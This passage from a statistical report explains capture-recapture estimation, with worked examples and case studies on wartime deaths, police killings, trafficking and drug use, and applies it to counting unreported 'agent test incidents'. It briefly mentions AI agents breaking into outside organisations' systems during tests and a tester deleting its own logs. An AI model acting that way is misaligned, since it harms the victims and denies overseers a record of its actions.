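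Statisticians disagree about how many terms to keep. Fienberg recommended the fewest that describe the data adequately, since each extra term makes the estimate less certain, though he warned that too few would bias it. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to keep every pairwise term, because dropping one adds another assumption that may be wrong. With short lists, Fienberg's approach may miss real dependence, while keeping every pairwise term gives an interval too wide to be useful.

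Longer lists narrow the interval but may not show which model is right. Nils Lid Hjort's 2026 paper on killings in Guatemala, also titled *Counting the Uncounted*, uses three lists that together identify 47,803 victims. Hjort started with a model that treats the lists as independent, considered 28 ways of adjusting two patterns, and chose the one that best fitted the seven counts. It gives a total of 127,314, with a 95 per cent interval of 124,341 to 130,415. The log-linear model with all three pairs fits the same counts perfectly and gives about 395,000. Hjort's chosen model adjusts two of the seen patterns and assumes that the unseen one needs no adjustment. The counts cannot confirm that assumption, and the interval is calculated as if it were true.

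### Empty overlaps

Lists of hidden cases often have no incidents in common. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) found this to be normal in data on human trafficking. Two lists may share no incidents because there is a structural reason they can't overlap, because cases on one are less likely to reach the other, or because the lists are short.

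Their artificial example has 40 cases on list A only, 30 on B only, 20 on C only and 6 on both A and B. No other lists overlap. Four of the eight log-linear models give a usable total, ranging from 539 if all three lists are independent to 296 if the model allows for dependence between A and C and between B and C. Three others give no finite estimate. For example, if the model allows for dependence only between A and B, researchers have to estimate C's coverage from its overlap with the other lists. That overlap is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The model that allows for dependence between all three pairs has no unique answer.

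Standard software can hide these failures. When two lists have no overlap, the best-fitting value of their dependence term is minus infinity. Chan and colleagues show that a common program instead returns around −20 with a standard error in the thousands, which makes the term look uninformative. They recommend first checking whether an estimate exists, and provide software to do it.

They also test whether an empty overlap is surprising enough to justify a dependence term. If the model without that term predicts an overlap of 1.5 incidents, chance would produce an empty overlap about 22 per cent of the time. At a predicted overlap of 4, this falls to 1.8 per cent, just below the 2 per cent threshold they suggest. Two short lists of agent test incidents would rarely have a predicted overlap that large, so an empty overlap would be weak evidence that the lists are dependent.

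To calculate an interval, Chan and colleagues draw many new samples from the observed cases and choose the model again for each one. The interval therefore includes the uncertainty from choosing among the models they consider, but not the uncertainty about the three-way term, which they always leave out.

### Dependence in one direction

Dependence between reports of agent tests often runs in one direction, which a log-linear term for two lists can't represent. A lab that finds an incident can notify the victim, but a victim usually can't identify the lab responsible. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data* (Schaller, Titman and McCrea, 2026) offers a model that can represent this direction. Every case starts on no list, and the rate at which it enters one list can change once it is on another.

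The model can also include an absorbing list, meaning that once a case is recorded there, no later list can record it. Death registers are the usual example. Confidentiality agreements with victims could have a similar effect if they kept an incident from reaching the press. In simulations with an absorbing list, ordinary log-linear models tended to overestimate the total, and choosing the one with the best AIC did not generally help. The data were simulated from Schaller and colleagues' own model, which gave that model an advantage. On real stroke records, their method estimated 777 to 816 cases, and log-linear models estimated about 1,000.

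Estimating a separate effect in each direction takes more lists than estimating one shared effect, and researchers still have to leave out the highest-order term. The method also doesn't use the dates of the reports. For agent tests, those dates and accounts of who told whom would be more direct evidence of one-way dependence than the counts are.

### Chao's lower bound

In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a formula that gives a minimum for the number of unseen incidents instead of a best estimate. It uses only the number of incidents on exactly one list and the number on exactly two. For three lists, the minimum is the square of the first number divided by three times the second. In the example, 57 incidents are on one list and 13 are on two, so the minimum is 57 × 57 ÷ (3 × 13), or about 83 unseen incidents, which makes the minimum total about 155.

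The formula allows some incidents to be harder to find than others. It gives a minimum because incidents that are very hard to find add many cases to the unseen count but few to the lists. However, it assumes that a given incident has the same chance of appearing on each list, and that appearing on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on another. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues consider equal chances across lists implausible for data about people. Equal chances are also implausible here, since the labs' list has 42 incidents and the victims' list only 21.

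When this assumption fails, the result may not be a minimum. Suppose there are 100 incidents, all equally easy to find, and three independent lists capture 50, 20 and 10 per cent of them. On average, 49 incidents are on one list, 14 on two and 1 on all three. The formula gives 57 unseen incidents instead of the true 36, so the "minimum" total is 121. Researchers could therefore report 155 as a rough guide, but not as a proven lower limit.

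### Hidden classes

Latent-class models assume that the incidents fall into a few hidden groups, such as conspicuous and obscure ones, and that within each group the lists are independent and every incident has the same chance of being on a given list. Researchers don't have to assign incidents to groups, because the model estimates the groups from the patterns of overlap between lists. In principle, it can therefore correct for severity even when nobody has recorded it.

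Three lists are too few to fit a model with two groups. The model has eight unknowns: the total, the share of incidents in one group, and three capture probabilities for each group. Three lists provide only seven counts. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that the counts can determine the unseen share only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so two groups require at least four lists and three groups at least six.

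The statistician William Link showed in 2003 that populations of different sizes can produce the same capture data if their members differ in how easy they are to find. The table gives an example, constructed using a method from Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues. In population 1, 60 incidents each have a 40 per cent chance of being on any given list, and 10 have an 80 per cent chance. In population 2, 40 incidents have a 20 per cent chance and 40 have a 60 per cent chance. For each incident, being on one list does not affect the chance of being on another.

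| Average number of incidents | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On all three lists | 9 | 9 |
| On each pair of lists only | 7 | 7 |
| On each single list only | 9 | 9 |
| On no list | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 70 | 80 |

The two populations have the same seven expected counts, but population 2 has almost twice as many unseen incidents. Longer lists would not help tell the populations apart, because they would only measure the same seven proportions more precisely.

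Daniel Manrique-Vallier's widely used method from 2016 allows for many groups and uses a Bayesian prior, a starting assumption about how the groups are likely to look, to favour simpler explanations. The method produces an estimate even when the counts alone can't determine one, but that estimate then depends partly on the prior. On the same trafficking data from the Netherlands, it gave a high total where a log-linear model chosen by AIC gave a low one, according to *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). When two of the lists were merged or one was left out, leaving five, the log-linear model gave the high total and Manrique-Vallier's method gave the low one.

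A recent version resembles the problem of agent tests because it counts incidents of different sizes. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, sort reports of deadly incidents at sea into four lists, from international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model jointly estimates the hidden groups and the number of deaths per incident. The estimated chance that at least one source reports an incident is slightly above 60 per cent for the smallest incidents and roughly 75 per cent for larger ones.

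Zens and Sigman allow up to 100 groups, although four lists can support only two without a prior. They tried 243 other priors and got broadly similar results, so the estimate doesn't depend on one particular prior. But all the versions assume that the lists are independent within each group. If newspapers repeat what governments announce, that assumption fails and the estimate is probably too low. The models in *Estimating the size of a closed population* (2021) let pairs of lists depend on each other within a group, but this adds still more terms to estimate from the data.

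A more modest response, proposed in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016), is to estimate only the cases with more than some minimum chance of capture. For agent tests, this would exclude a break-in where the company keeps no logs and the tester has deleted its own. This total would be easier to defend, but it would leave out some of the incidents people most want to know about.

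### Adjusting for recorded traits

If researchers know which incidents were severe, they can use the doubly robust method that Manjari Das, Edward Kennedy and Nicholas Jewell describe in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*. It assumes that two of the lists are independent among incidents with the same recorded traits, such as severity. It estimates each incident's chance of being on at least one list and counts the incident as one divided by that chance.

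In the severity example with labs and the press, a severe incident has a 92 per cent chance of being on at least one list, so each listed one counts as 1.09 incidents. A minor incident has a 33.5 per cent chance, so each listed one counts as almost 3. Adding these up gives the true total of 100, the same result as splitting the lists by severity.

Unlike splitting, the method can handle many traits at once, including continuous ones such as the length of a run. Researchers can use machine learning to estimate how the traits affect the probability of capture. These estimates are often somewhat wrong, but the method combines them so that their errors multiply, and two errors of 10 per cent leave one of roughly 1 per cent. The total can therefore be accurate even if some of the estimated probabilities are poor, which is how the method got its name. The software package *drpop* (2021) implements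 the method.

Like splitting, the method can't correct for a lab telling a victim about an incident, and it works poorly with short lists. In the worked example, only 6 incidents appear on both the labs' and the victims' lists, which is too few for much machine learning. Missing details are less of a problem. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* extends the method to incomplete records, so researchers would not have to discard every report with a gap.

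*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) combines this approach with log-linear models. With three lists, the method only requires two of them to be independent among incidents that have the same traits and that the third list missed. In the worked example, applying it to the lab and victim lists without using any traits gives a total of 162. The log-linear model that gave the same total also required these two lists to be independent among incidents the press had covered, which is unnecessary.

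### Varying the assumption

All of these methods still need an identifying assumption. Fienberg wrote of his own method in 1972 that "we have no way of checking this assumption". Simulations can't check it either, because whoever writes the simulation decides whether the assumption holds in the simulated data. The estimators in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), for example, perform well on simulated data that satisfy their assumption. This supports the mathematics but doesn't show whether real data satisfy the assumption.

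Researchers can, however, show how the total changes as they vary the assumption. In the worked example, the odds ratio between labs and victims was 1.67 among incidents the press covered. The total of 222 rests on the assumption that the ratio is also 1.67 among incidents the press missed. The table shows the totals for other ratios, all of which fit the seven counts perfectly.

| Odds ratio among incidents the press missed | Unseen | Total |
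|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (half as large) | 75 | 147 |
| 1 (labs and victims independent) | 90 | 162 |
| 1.67 (the same) | 150 | 222 |
| 3.33 (twice as large) | 300 | 372 |

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy formalize this. Researchers set a limit on how far the three-way term can be from zero, and the method returns a range for the total. If the odds ratio could be anywhere from half to twice as large, the total is between 147 and 372, before allowing for chance.

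The range is informative only if researchers can defend the limits. If differences in severity were the only source of dependence, the two odds ratios might be close. In the severity example with three lists, the odds ratio between the lab and victim lists is 2.10 among incidents the press covered and 1.84 among those it missed. This small difference made the estimate 107 instead of 100. But if labs notified victims mainly about incidents that stayed out of the news, the ratio could be much higher among incidents the press missed. Testers' records of whom they notified would help researchers judge whether this happened.

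A fourth list, such as bug bounty records, would let researchers model more kinds of dependence, but the remaining assumption would be harder to judge. Instead of assuming that two odds ratios are equal, as they do with three lists, they would have to assume that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out that few people could say whether that is plausible. They suggest looking for two lists that are credibly independent and basing the estimate on that pair. With four lists of people killed in Kosovo, they estimated 9,691 deaths using one such pair and 16,941 using the standard four-list assumption.

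In the worked example, treating labs and victims as independent overall gives an estimated total of 42 × 21 ÷ 6 = 147 incidents. This method is simple to explain, but the people compiling real lists of agent test incidents would have to show that labs and victims found the incidents independently.

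## How the method has done in counting deaths

Statisticians have used multiple-systems estimation to count deaths in several wars and killings by American police. In the four cases below, a later register, list or survey gives some check on the estimate.

| Case | Different deaths on the lists | Estimated total (95% interval) | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, March to June 1999 | 4,400 | 10,356 (9,002–12,122) | A name-by-name register has 9,790 |
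| Peru, 1980 to 2000 | 21,951 | 69,280 (61,007–77,552) | Re-estimates with a new list give 58,234 or 65,958 |
| US police killings, 2003–2009 and 2011 | About 5,300 | About 7,400, or 10,000 after a correction | Counts for 2015 suggest almost 1,200 a year |
| Gaza, October 2023 to June 2024 | Over 28,000 | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | A household survey of a longer period gives 75,200 |

### Kosovo

Ball, Betts and colleagues (2002), in *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo March–June 1999*, estimated how many Kosovo Albanians were killed that spring. The result became expert testimony at the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president. They used four lists of victims. Three came from interviews by the American Bar Association and its partners (1,528 victims), Human Rights Watch (685) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (1,786). The fourth came from exhumations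 for the war crimes tribunal (1,910). Together the lists named 4,400 different people, of whom 3,218 were on only one list and 27 were on all four.

Applied to each of the six possible pairs of lists, the pond formula gives between 5,462 and 9,692 deaths, all below the later count. The lists shared more victims than independent lists would, perhaps because killings with many surviving witnesses tended to appear on all of them. Ball and colleagues used log-linear models and chose among them by how well each fitted the observed overlaps. The choice greatly affected the total, since the standard four-list assumption gives 16,941, the much higher figure mentioned earlier.

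The main check on the estimate is the Kosovo Memory Book, a register that human rights groups in Serbia and Kosovo compiled over more than a decade. It names 13,517 people who died or disappeared because of the war between 1998 and 2000. *A Triumph of Remembering* (Spagat 2014) counts 9,790 violent deaths in the register for the period the estimate covers. The estimate was 6 per cent higher than that count.

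This check depends on the register being accurate, and there is strong evidence that it is. *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (Krüger and Ball, 2014) compared the register with ten other databases, including the four behind the 2002 estimate. The register's compilers had never had access to those four, yet they had found nearly everyone listed in them. After matching by computer and two rounds of matching samples by hand, a few entries remained unmatched, mostly because they lacked dates or had garbled names. Scaled up from the samples, the total is roughly 150 such entries. Even if every one was a real and separate death, they would equal only about 1 per cent of the register. Ball worked on both the estimate and the evaluation, but a household survey that used none of these lists gave a consistent result. It estimated 12,010 violent deaths from January 1998 to September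 1999, with an interval of 5,500 to 18,300, and the register has 12,965.

The estimate matched the register less closely by region than in total, because some of the regional errors cancelled out. It was 25 per cent too high in the north, 37 per cent in the south and 22 per cent in the east, but 13 per cent too low in the west.

The two totals may also cover different people. The estimate is for Albanian civilians, but Spagat mentions no such limit on the 9,790. Soldiers and police make up 24 per cent of the whole register. If their share was the same that spring, only about 7,500 of the 9,790 were civilians, and the estimate was nearly 40 per cent too high. The true error is probably smaller, because the estimate may include fighters too. Krüger and Ball note that the other databases may have listed some of them as civilians.

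False reports could explain part of any excess. The register's staff rejected 2,881 reported deaths, including those of 1,308 people who turned out to be alive. Spagat points out that a false record adds more than one death to an estimate, because it usually appears on only one list and so makes the lists look less complete than they are.

### Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated the war between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. *How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003), written for the commission, estimated 69,280 deaths, far more than most earlier figures. It attributed 46 per cent to the Shining Path and 30 per cent to the state. The study divided the country into 59 areas and merged the four smallest of its six lists into one because many overlaps between lists were empty.

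Only the commission's own list covered the Shining Path's victims well. It had 9,034 of the 9,336 known to the six lists, while the other five had 707 entries between them. One human rights group had recorded 2,933 killings by the state and 78 by the Shining Path. With so little overlap, a direct estimate of the Shining Path's killings was impossible in most areas. As HRDAG's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* explains, the analysts instead estimated the killings by both sides together, then those by the state alone, and subtracted. (HRDAG, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, is the organisation in which Ball and others did much of this work.)

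Rendon, an economist, argued in 2012 that the subtraction overestimated the Shining Path's killings, and put the total at about 28,000 killings, 60 per cent of them by the state. In a 2019 analysis, Rendon estimated deaths directly for the 9 areas with enough data and extrapolated to the other 50. This gave an estimate of about 48,000 deaths, with 18,341 (15,637 to 21,045) attributed to the Shining Path, fewer than to the state.

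Two of the original analysts, Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, replied using a list of 20,468 names that a government project had collected and that had not been available in 2003. It included 12,442 victims of the Shining Path. The perpetrator was missing from some records, and both sides agreed that analysts should treat this as missing information and fill in a likely perpetrator. After this step, the old and new lists together contain 19,636 different victims of the Shining Path, according to HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru*. Rendon's estimate was supposed to include undocumented deaths, but it was lower than this count of documented ones.

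Rendon answered that the documented count, before missing perpetrators are filled in, is 17,687, which is closer to 18,341 than to the commission's 31,331. But a documented count is a minimum, so an estimate isn't more likely to be right because it is close to that count. If 18,341 were right, the lists would include 96 per cent of the Shining Path's victims. Yet the older lists contained only a third of the victims on the new one (4,090 of 12,442). A simple two-list estimate from the old and new data gives 32,691, although HRDAG warns that the lists are not independent.

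Missed matches between the old and new lists would make the documented count too high, so Rendon's figure could in principle still be right. Rendon's estimate without filling in missing perpetrators is 15,089. For that to be possible, the two lists would have to share at least 6,689 victims, and the analysts found 4,091. An error of this size is unlikely, because the analysts had looked hard for matches and found 619 duplicates within the new list that its compilers had missed.

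Rendon's criticism of the subtraction is stronger. The result includes the errors of both estimates, and in some areas it implies a negative number of killings. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, concede that many of the 2003 solutions were improvised and relied on untestable assumptions. With the new list, they no longer needed to subtract. They used seven lists with 34,962 different names, and replaced the log-linear model with a latent-class model.

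Their recommended estimate of 58,234 deaths (56,741 to 61,289) is below the whole 2003 interval. A second version, with a starting assumption that favoured high capture probabilities less, gives 65,958 (61,462 to 75,387). The two intervals don't overlap, even though the lists and the model are the same. Each interval describes only the uncertainty under its own starting assumption, so a reader who saw just one would be far too confident.

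Most of the difference comes from killings by the state, which number 22,331 in the first version and 29,391 in the second. In a few regions, many lists had no victims in common, and the estimate grew without limit until the analysts strengthened the starting assumption. This happened even in regions with fairly large samples.

The new data therefore support the commission's finding that the Shining Path killed more people than the state. The probability that it did is almost 100 per cent in the first version and about 90 per cent in the second. The total is less certain, because Peru has no register like Kosovo's and all three people who made the re-estimates also worked on the original. The new list showed that a low estimate was wrong, but it can't show which of the higher ones is right.

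### Killings by US police

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used to collect reports of people who died during arrest through its Arrest-Related Deaths programme. In 2015 it published an assessment that compared the homicides recorded by the programme with those in the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The programme had recorded at most about half of the people whom police killed, and the two lists together had recorded about 72 per cent. The assessment estimated that police killed 928 people a year, assuming that a death's presence on one list did not affect its chance of being on the other.

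Kristian Lum and Patrick Ball doubted that assumption in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (2015). Both lists relied heavily on what police departments disclosed, so a killing that a department kept off one was likely to be missing from the other. To correct for this, Lum and Ball took values for the strength of the dependence from other countries, where researchers had more than two lists of killings and could estimate it. This raised the estimated total to about 10,000, or 1,250 a year.

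Newspapers began to count such killings systematically in 2015. The comparison of The Guardian's list with death records, described earlier, gave 1,166 deaths for that year. The original estimate is 20 per cent lower, and the corrected one is 7 per cent higher. The years differ, so the number of killings may have changed, but the correction appears to have been in the right direction and about the right size.

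A similar correction for agent tests would need a similar source of values. Lists of killings would be a doubtful source, because a witness to a killing can tell several organisations what happened, whereas the victim of an agent's break-in often learns of it only from the lab.

### Gaza

In a January 2025 paper in The Lancet, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. They used hospital records from Gaza's health ministry, an online form on which families could report deaths to the ministry, and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths. The ministry had reported 37,877, so by this estimate it had missed 41 per cent of the deaths.

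The online form could make the estimate too high. It was meant largely for deaths that hospitals had not recorded, which would make its overlap with the hospital list too small. It also let in errors. In 2025 the ministry removed more than a thousand names from its official list, most of which had come through the form. Some of those people had died of natural causes, and others were in prison. The obituaries could make the estimate too low if people with well-connected families were more likely to appear both in them and on the ministry's lists.

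A household survey by Spagat and colleagues, published in The Lancet Global Health in 2026, used none of the lists and instead asked 2,000 households who had died. It estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's toll at that time was about 45,800. If the ministry had continued to miss the same share of deaths as in the Lancet estimate, the total would have been about 78,000, well inside the survey's interval.

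Estimates from two quite different methods thus exceed the ministry's count by a similar proportion. This supports the Lancet total more than the accuracy of the lists, because errors in the lists may have cancelled out in the total. The survey has a gap too, because interviewers can't question a household in which everyone has died.

### What these cases had that agent tests lack

All four estimates drew on thousands of records, and those in Kosovo and Peru depended on names. The Kosovo sources mentioned about seven times as many victims in anonymous groups as by name, but Ball and colleagues couldn't match the groups reliably enough to include them in the model. Public reports of agent tests often resemble these anonymous groups, because testers withhold the names of affected organisations. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. A list of them would be useful if researchers could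 see it, but it would be much shorter than the shortest Kosovo list. The Peru estimate had problems where the lists didn't overlap, even with 34,962 names.

The number of lists mattered less than which cases they covered. Peru had six lists in 2003, but five of them rarely recorded the Shining Path's victims, and merging or remodelling those lists could not create the missing overlap. A direct estimate became possible only with a new list that covered these victims. Break-ins that leave no visible damage pose the same problem, because hardly anyone but the lab is likely to find them. More sources of public reports would help little if they all miss the same incidents.

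A death is also an easier event to agree on than an incident in an agent test. Two organisations that record the same named person's death are counting the same thing, even if they disagree about the date. Disputes arose over how to classify deaths, such as whether a victim was a fighter or who the killer was. In Peru's combined data, 9 per cent of the records named no perpetrator, and analysts could use the other 91 per cent to assign likely perpetrators to them. The proportions are closer to the reverse in victims' reports of break-ins, because most victims can't tell an agent test from an ordinary attack. Researchers would have too few attributed cases to learn from, and most of those would be cases that labs had already confirmed.

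The register compiled afterwards made the Kosovo estimate credible. Its staff spent years on interviews and documents, averaged eight sources per confirmed victim, and rejected reports that didn't hold up. Nobody could build an equivalent for agent tests from victims' testimony, because many victims don't know they were harmed. A household survey has no obvious counterpart either, because most website owners in a random sample would report noticing nothing. The labs' own logs come closest to such a register, but a lab may not have kept them, and outsiders can't search them without its permission.

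## How the method has done with slavery, drug use and disease

Researchers could check the estimates of deaths against a register, a new list or a survey. They can rarely do this for slavery, drug use and many diseases, and the agencies that keep the lists often pass cases to one another. Reports of agent tests have both problems, so the studies of slavery, drug use and disease are a better guide than the studies of deaths to how much to trust an estimate of incidents.

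### Modern slavery in the UK

The UK's National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking in 2013. *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) used five lists to estimate how many there were in total. Silverman was then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the government used the estimate in its case for the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

| List | People on it | Also on another list |
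|---|---|---|
| Police and National Crime Agency | 1,169 | 174 (15%) |
| Other government bodies | 807 | 112 (14%) |
| Charities and other non-governmental groups | 567 | 104 (18%) |
| General public | 336 | 20 (6%) |
| Local authorities | 94 | 40 (43%) |

Only 221 people were on more than one list, and only seven were on more than two. A log-linear model gave an estimated total of 11,313 victims, with a 95 per cent interval of 9,918 to 13,046, so the agency knew of about a quarter of them.

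The model also showed which lists depended on each other. People known to local authorities were unusually likely to be known to charities and the police. Silverman suggested that these bodies refer victims to one another, especially children, whose consent they don't need. People reported by the public were less likely than expected to be on most of the other lists, possibly because such reports often lack detail and some may not have been matched to the same person on another list. Missed matches would make the estimated total too high, but leaving out the public's list changed it only slightly.

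No such model can count victims who had no chance of appearing on any of the lists. Silverman mentions people still under a trafficker's control, people who escape and leave the country, and people who don't see themselves as victims. Some of them had a small chance of reaching a list, which a good model might allow for, but others had none. Suppose 100 victims could appear on two independent lists, which record 40 and 20 of them, with 8 on both. The pond formula correctly gives 100. If another 100 victims have no chance of appearing on either list, the counts don't change, so the formula still gives 100 although the true total is 200. The same is true of break-ins that left no record with either the victim or the lab.

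Silverman called the findings tentative, but by 2018 the Home Office was describing them as the most robust estimate to date. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) challenged that description in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objecting mainly to how Silverman chose the model. He added dependences between pairs of lists one at a time, stopping when the next was not statistically significant, and then calculated the interval as if the final model had been certain from the start. When Whitehead and colleagues included dependences between all ten pairs, the total hardly changed, at 11,233, but the interval was more than four times as wide, running from 6,155 to 20,761.

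They also worked backward, starting with every dependence between two or three lists and removing those that added little. This gave a total of 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap Silverman's. Both procedures are standard, and the data give no strong reason to prefer either.

Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, had found a similar problem with high estimates. Averaging many models gave a UK total of 23,000, with an interval of 10,400 to 33,300, but only 11,400 without the public's list. The answer therefore depended on the list with the least reliable matching, which contributed only 20 overlaps. Silverman judged the higher figures to be almost certainly spurious and proposed a Bayesian method that assumes at first that dependences are probably weak, then drops any with little support in the data. It gave about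 12,300, close to the 2014 figure. Whitehead and colleagues replied that this agreement proves little, because both methods rule out dependences among three or more lists from the start.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method against the critique in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. In *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection*, Silverman, Chan and Vincent (2023) agree that intervals which ignore the choice of model look too precise. They correct the intervals by extending the resampling method from their 2019 paper on sparse data to much larger sets of models. Five lists allow 6,893 models, so to save time they consider only those that did best on the original data, such as the top 50. This answers the first of Whitehead and colleagues' objections but not the second, because the method still leaves out the highest-order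 dependence.

The UK data make it likely that thousands of victims were unknown to the authorities. But defensible choices of model and lists give estimates from 5,552 to 23,000, so the data don't support a range as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000.

Whitehead and colleagues would track the number of known victims over time instead of estimating the total. That works only if agencies' ability to find victims stays steady or changes in ways researchers can measure. Neither condition held for agent tests in 2026, when labs began to search old logs and the number of known incidents jumped.

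### Drug use in England

Surveys seriously undercount people who use illegal drugs, as *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* notes, so health agencies often use capture-recapture instead. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) examined how well the method works with data on people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Their three lists covered people in treatment, people arrested for possession and people on probation, 192,551 in all.

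Four log-linear models fit these data perfectly, and each makes a different assumption about the people on no list. For each total, the last column gives the implied share of people on probation among the drug users whom treatment services and the police had both missed. It uses a formula from *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023).

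| Assumption | Estimated total | Implied share on probation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 | 12.8% |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 | 7.2% |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 | 6.2% |
| Each pair is equally dependent whether or not people are on the third list | 927,000 | 1.9% |

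Most researchers would choose the last model by convention. But its estimate of 927,000 is more than three times the published one and would mean that 2.7 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs. Experts consider that infeasible, and surveys and records of drug deaths don't support it. With a fourth list, of people in prison, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible estimate of 1,614,000.

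The counts can't show which share is right, but people who know the probation service could judge which is plausible much more easily than they could judge whether two odds ratios are equal. Researchers estimating agent test incidents could likewise state their assumption as the share of incidents that reporters found among those that labs and victims missed.

The figure of 927,000 also depends heavily on one small cell, the 349 people who had been arrested and were on probation but not in treatment. If record linkage had missed 100 people who belonged in that cell, correcting the error would lower the total by about 180,000, to about 747,000.

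### When one list feeds another

Jones and colleagues blame referrals for much of the problem. Police and probation officers send some drug users to treatment, and some people arrested for possession are later put on probation. Someone referred from one service to another appears on both lists, although the second service did not find them independently. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured", and counting them inflates the overlap between the lists.

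When incidents on one list are more likely to end up on the other, a two-list estimate of the total is too low. Suppose labs' internal records contain 40 of 100 incidents, and reporters independently find 20, of which 8 are in the records. The estimate is 40 × 20 ÷ 8 = 100, which is correct. If employees then tip off reporters about 8 more of the recorded incidents, the press list grows to 28 and the overlap to 16, so the estimate falls to 40 × 28 ÷ 16 = 70.

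The same tips instead raise an estimate that uses only what labs have published. If labs publish a random half of their 40 incidents, 4 of the reporters' original 20 will be among them. Employees have little reason to leak what is already public, so all 8 tips concern unpublished incidents. The press list grows to 28, but the overlap stays at 4, and the estimate is 20 × 28 ÷ 4 = 140.

With three lists, the estimate can also be biased upward or downward. Jones and colleagues simulated two populations of 200,000 people and applied the standard model, which allows for dependence between every pair of lists.

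In the first simulation, the lists were independent until 20 per cent of the people on the first and 30 per cent of those on the second were referred to the third. The model gave a total of 173,800, which is 13 per cent too low. People on the third list who had not come from the first were more likely to have come from the second, so among people on the third list, the first two overlapped less than independent lists would. The model applied the same pattern to everyone else, although the first two lists were independent there. Estimates for agent tests could be too low for the same reason if labs and victims each tip off reporters.

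In the second simulation, few people were on both the first and second lists, people on the second were often on the third, and a fifth of the people on the third were referred to the first. The model's estimate was 306,500, which is 53 per cent too high. The referrals increased the overlap between the first two lists, but only among people on the third. The model therefore underestimated how much being on one of the first two lists lowered the chance of being on the other for people not on the third. It accounted for the small overlap by adding more than 100,000 unseen people who did not exist.

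Something similar could happen with labs, reporters and victims in those three roles. Reporters look for incidents that labs withhold, so the labs' and reporters' lists have few incidents in common, while reporters also follow up on victims' public reports. If labs also learn of some incidents from victims and then disclose them, the estimate could be too high.

When Jones and colleagues built the correct pattern of referrals into their model of the second population, their estimate was 199,800, almost exactly right. They knew the correct pattern because they had designed the population. For real data, they advise choosing sources that don't refer cases to one another, or recording the date and origin of each entry so that researchers can remove likely referrals.

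Removing referrals can itself cause an error. If a lab notifies a victim within a day, nobody can know whether the victim would have noticed the break-in a week later. Dropping every notified victim from the victims' list would remove some who would have found out on their own, making the overlap too small and the estimated total too high.

### Disease surveillance

This problem is common in studies of disease because health services are supposed to refer patients to each other. One study looked for missing tuberculosis cases in England by comparing lists from clinicians, laboratories and public health staff, who work closely together according to Jones and colleagues. Another study compared doctors' patient lists with lists of people who had received prescriptions written by the same doctors. Two systems for reporting malaria tended to alert each other.

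Epidemiologists have argued over such studies for decades. The statistician Richard Cormack wrote in 1999, in an article about a measles epidemic, that many of their estimates were "not scientifically justified by the underlying data". Log-linear models usually assume that the highest-order dependence is zero, which Cormack called an "act of faith". Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, recount the exchange that followed with Hook and Regal, who defended the method and published recommendations for using it. They also trace the dispute to the 1820s, when the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up a similar method after a critic questioned its assumptions.

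Published studies don't always report whether anyone checked those assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, includes one study's estimate that a national hospital database contained 37 per cent of hantavirus cases (interval 34 to 41 per cent), but lists no check of any assumption for that study. Other studies discuss their limits more openly. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population*, which had three lists, suggests that the small overlap between them may explain its wide interval.

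Statistical scores can't replace such checks. Zhang and colleagues re-examined Jones and colleagues' second simulated population and found that no log-linear model puts the total between 310,000 and 860,000, although every number in that range fits the data equally well. A researcher who saw only the models' results might conclude that the data ruled out those totals.

In 1995 the International Working Group for Disease Monitoring and Forecasting published a two-part review of the method's theory and its use in human diseases. According to Whitehead and colleagues, the group warned that intervals will be too short if researchers don't account for how they chose the model. The group discussed resampling as a remedy but found serious difficulties with it.

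### How often the intervals contain the truth

A 95 per cent interval should contain the true total in 95 of every 100 studies. Researchers with two lists that meet the assumptions can achieve this even when the lists are short. *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture Recapture Experiments* (2023) proposes a Bayesian interval that, in simulations, contained the true total at least as often as stated and was usually much shorter than an earlier interval that also performs well.

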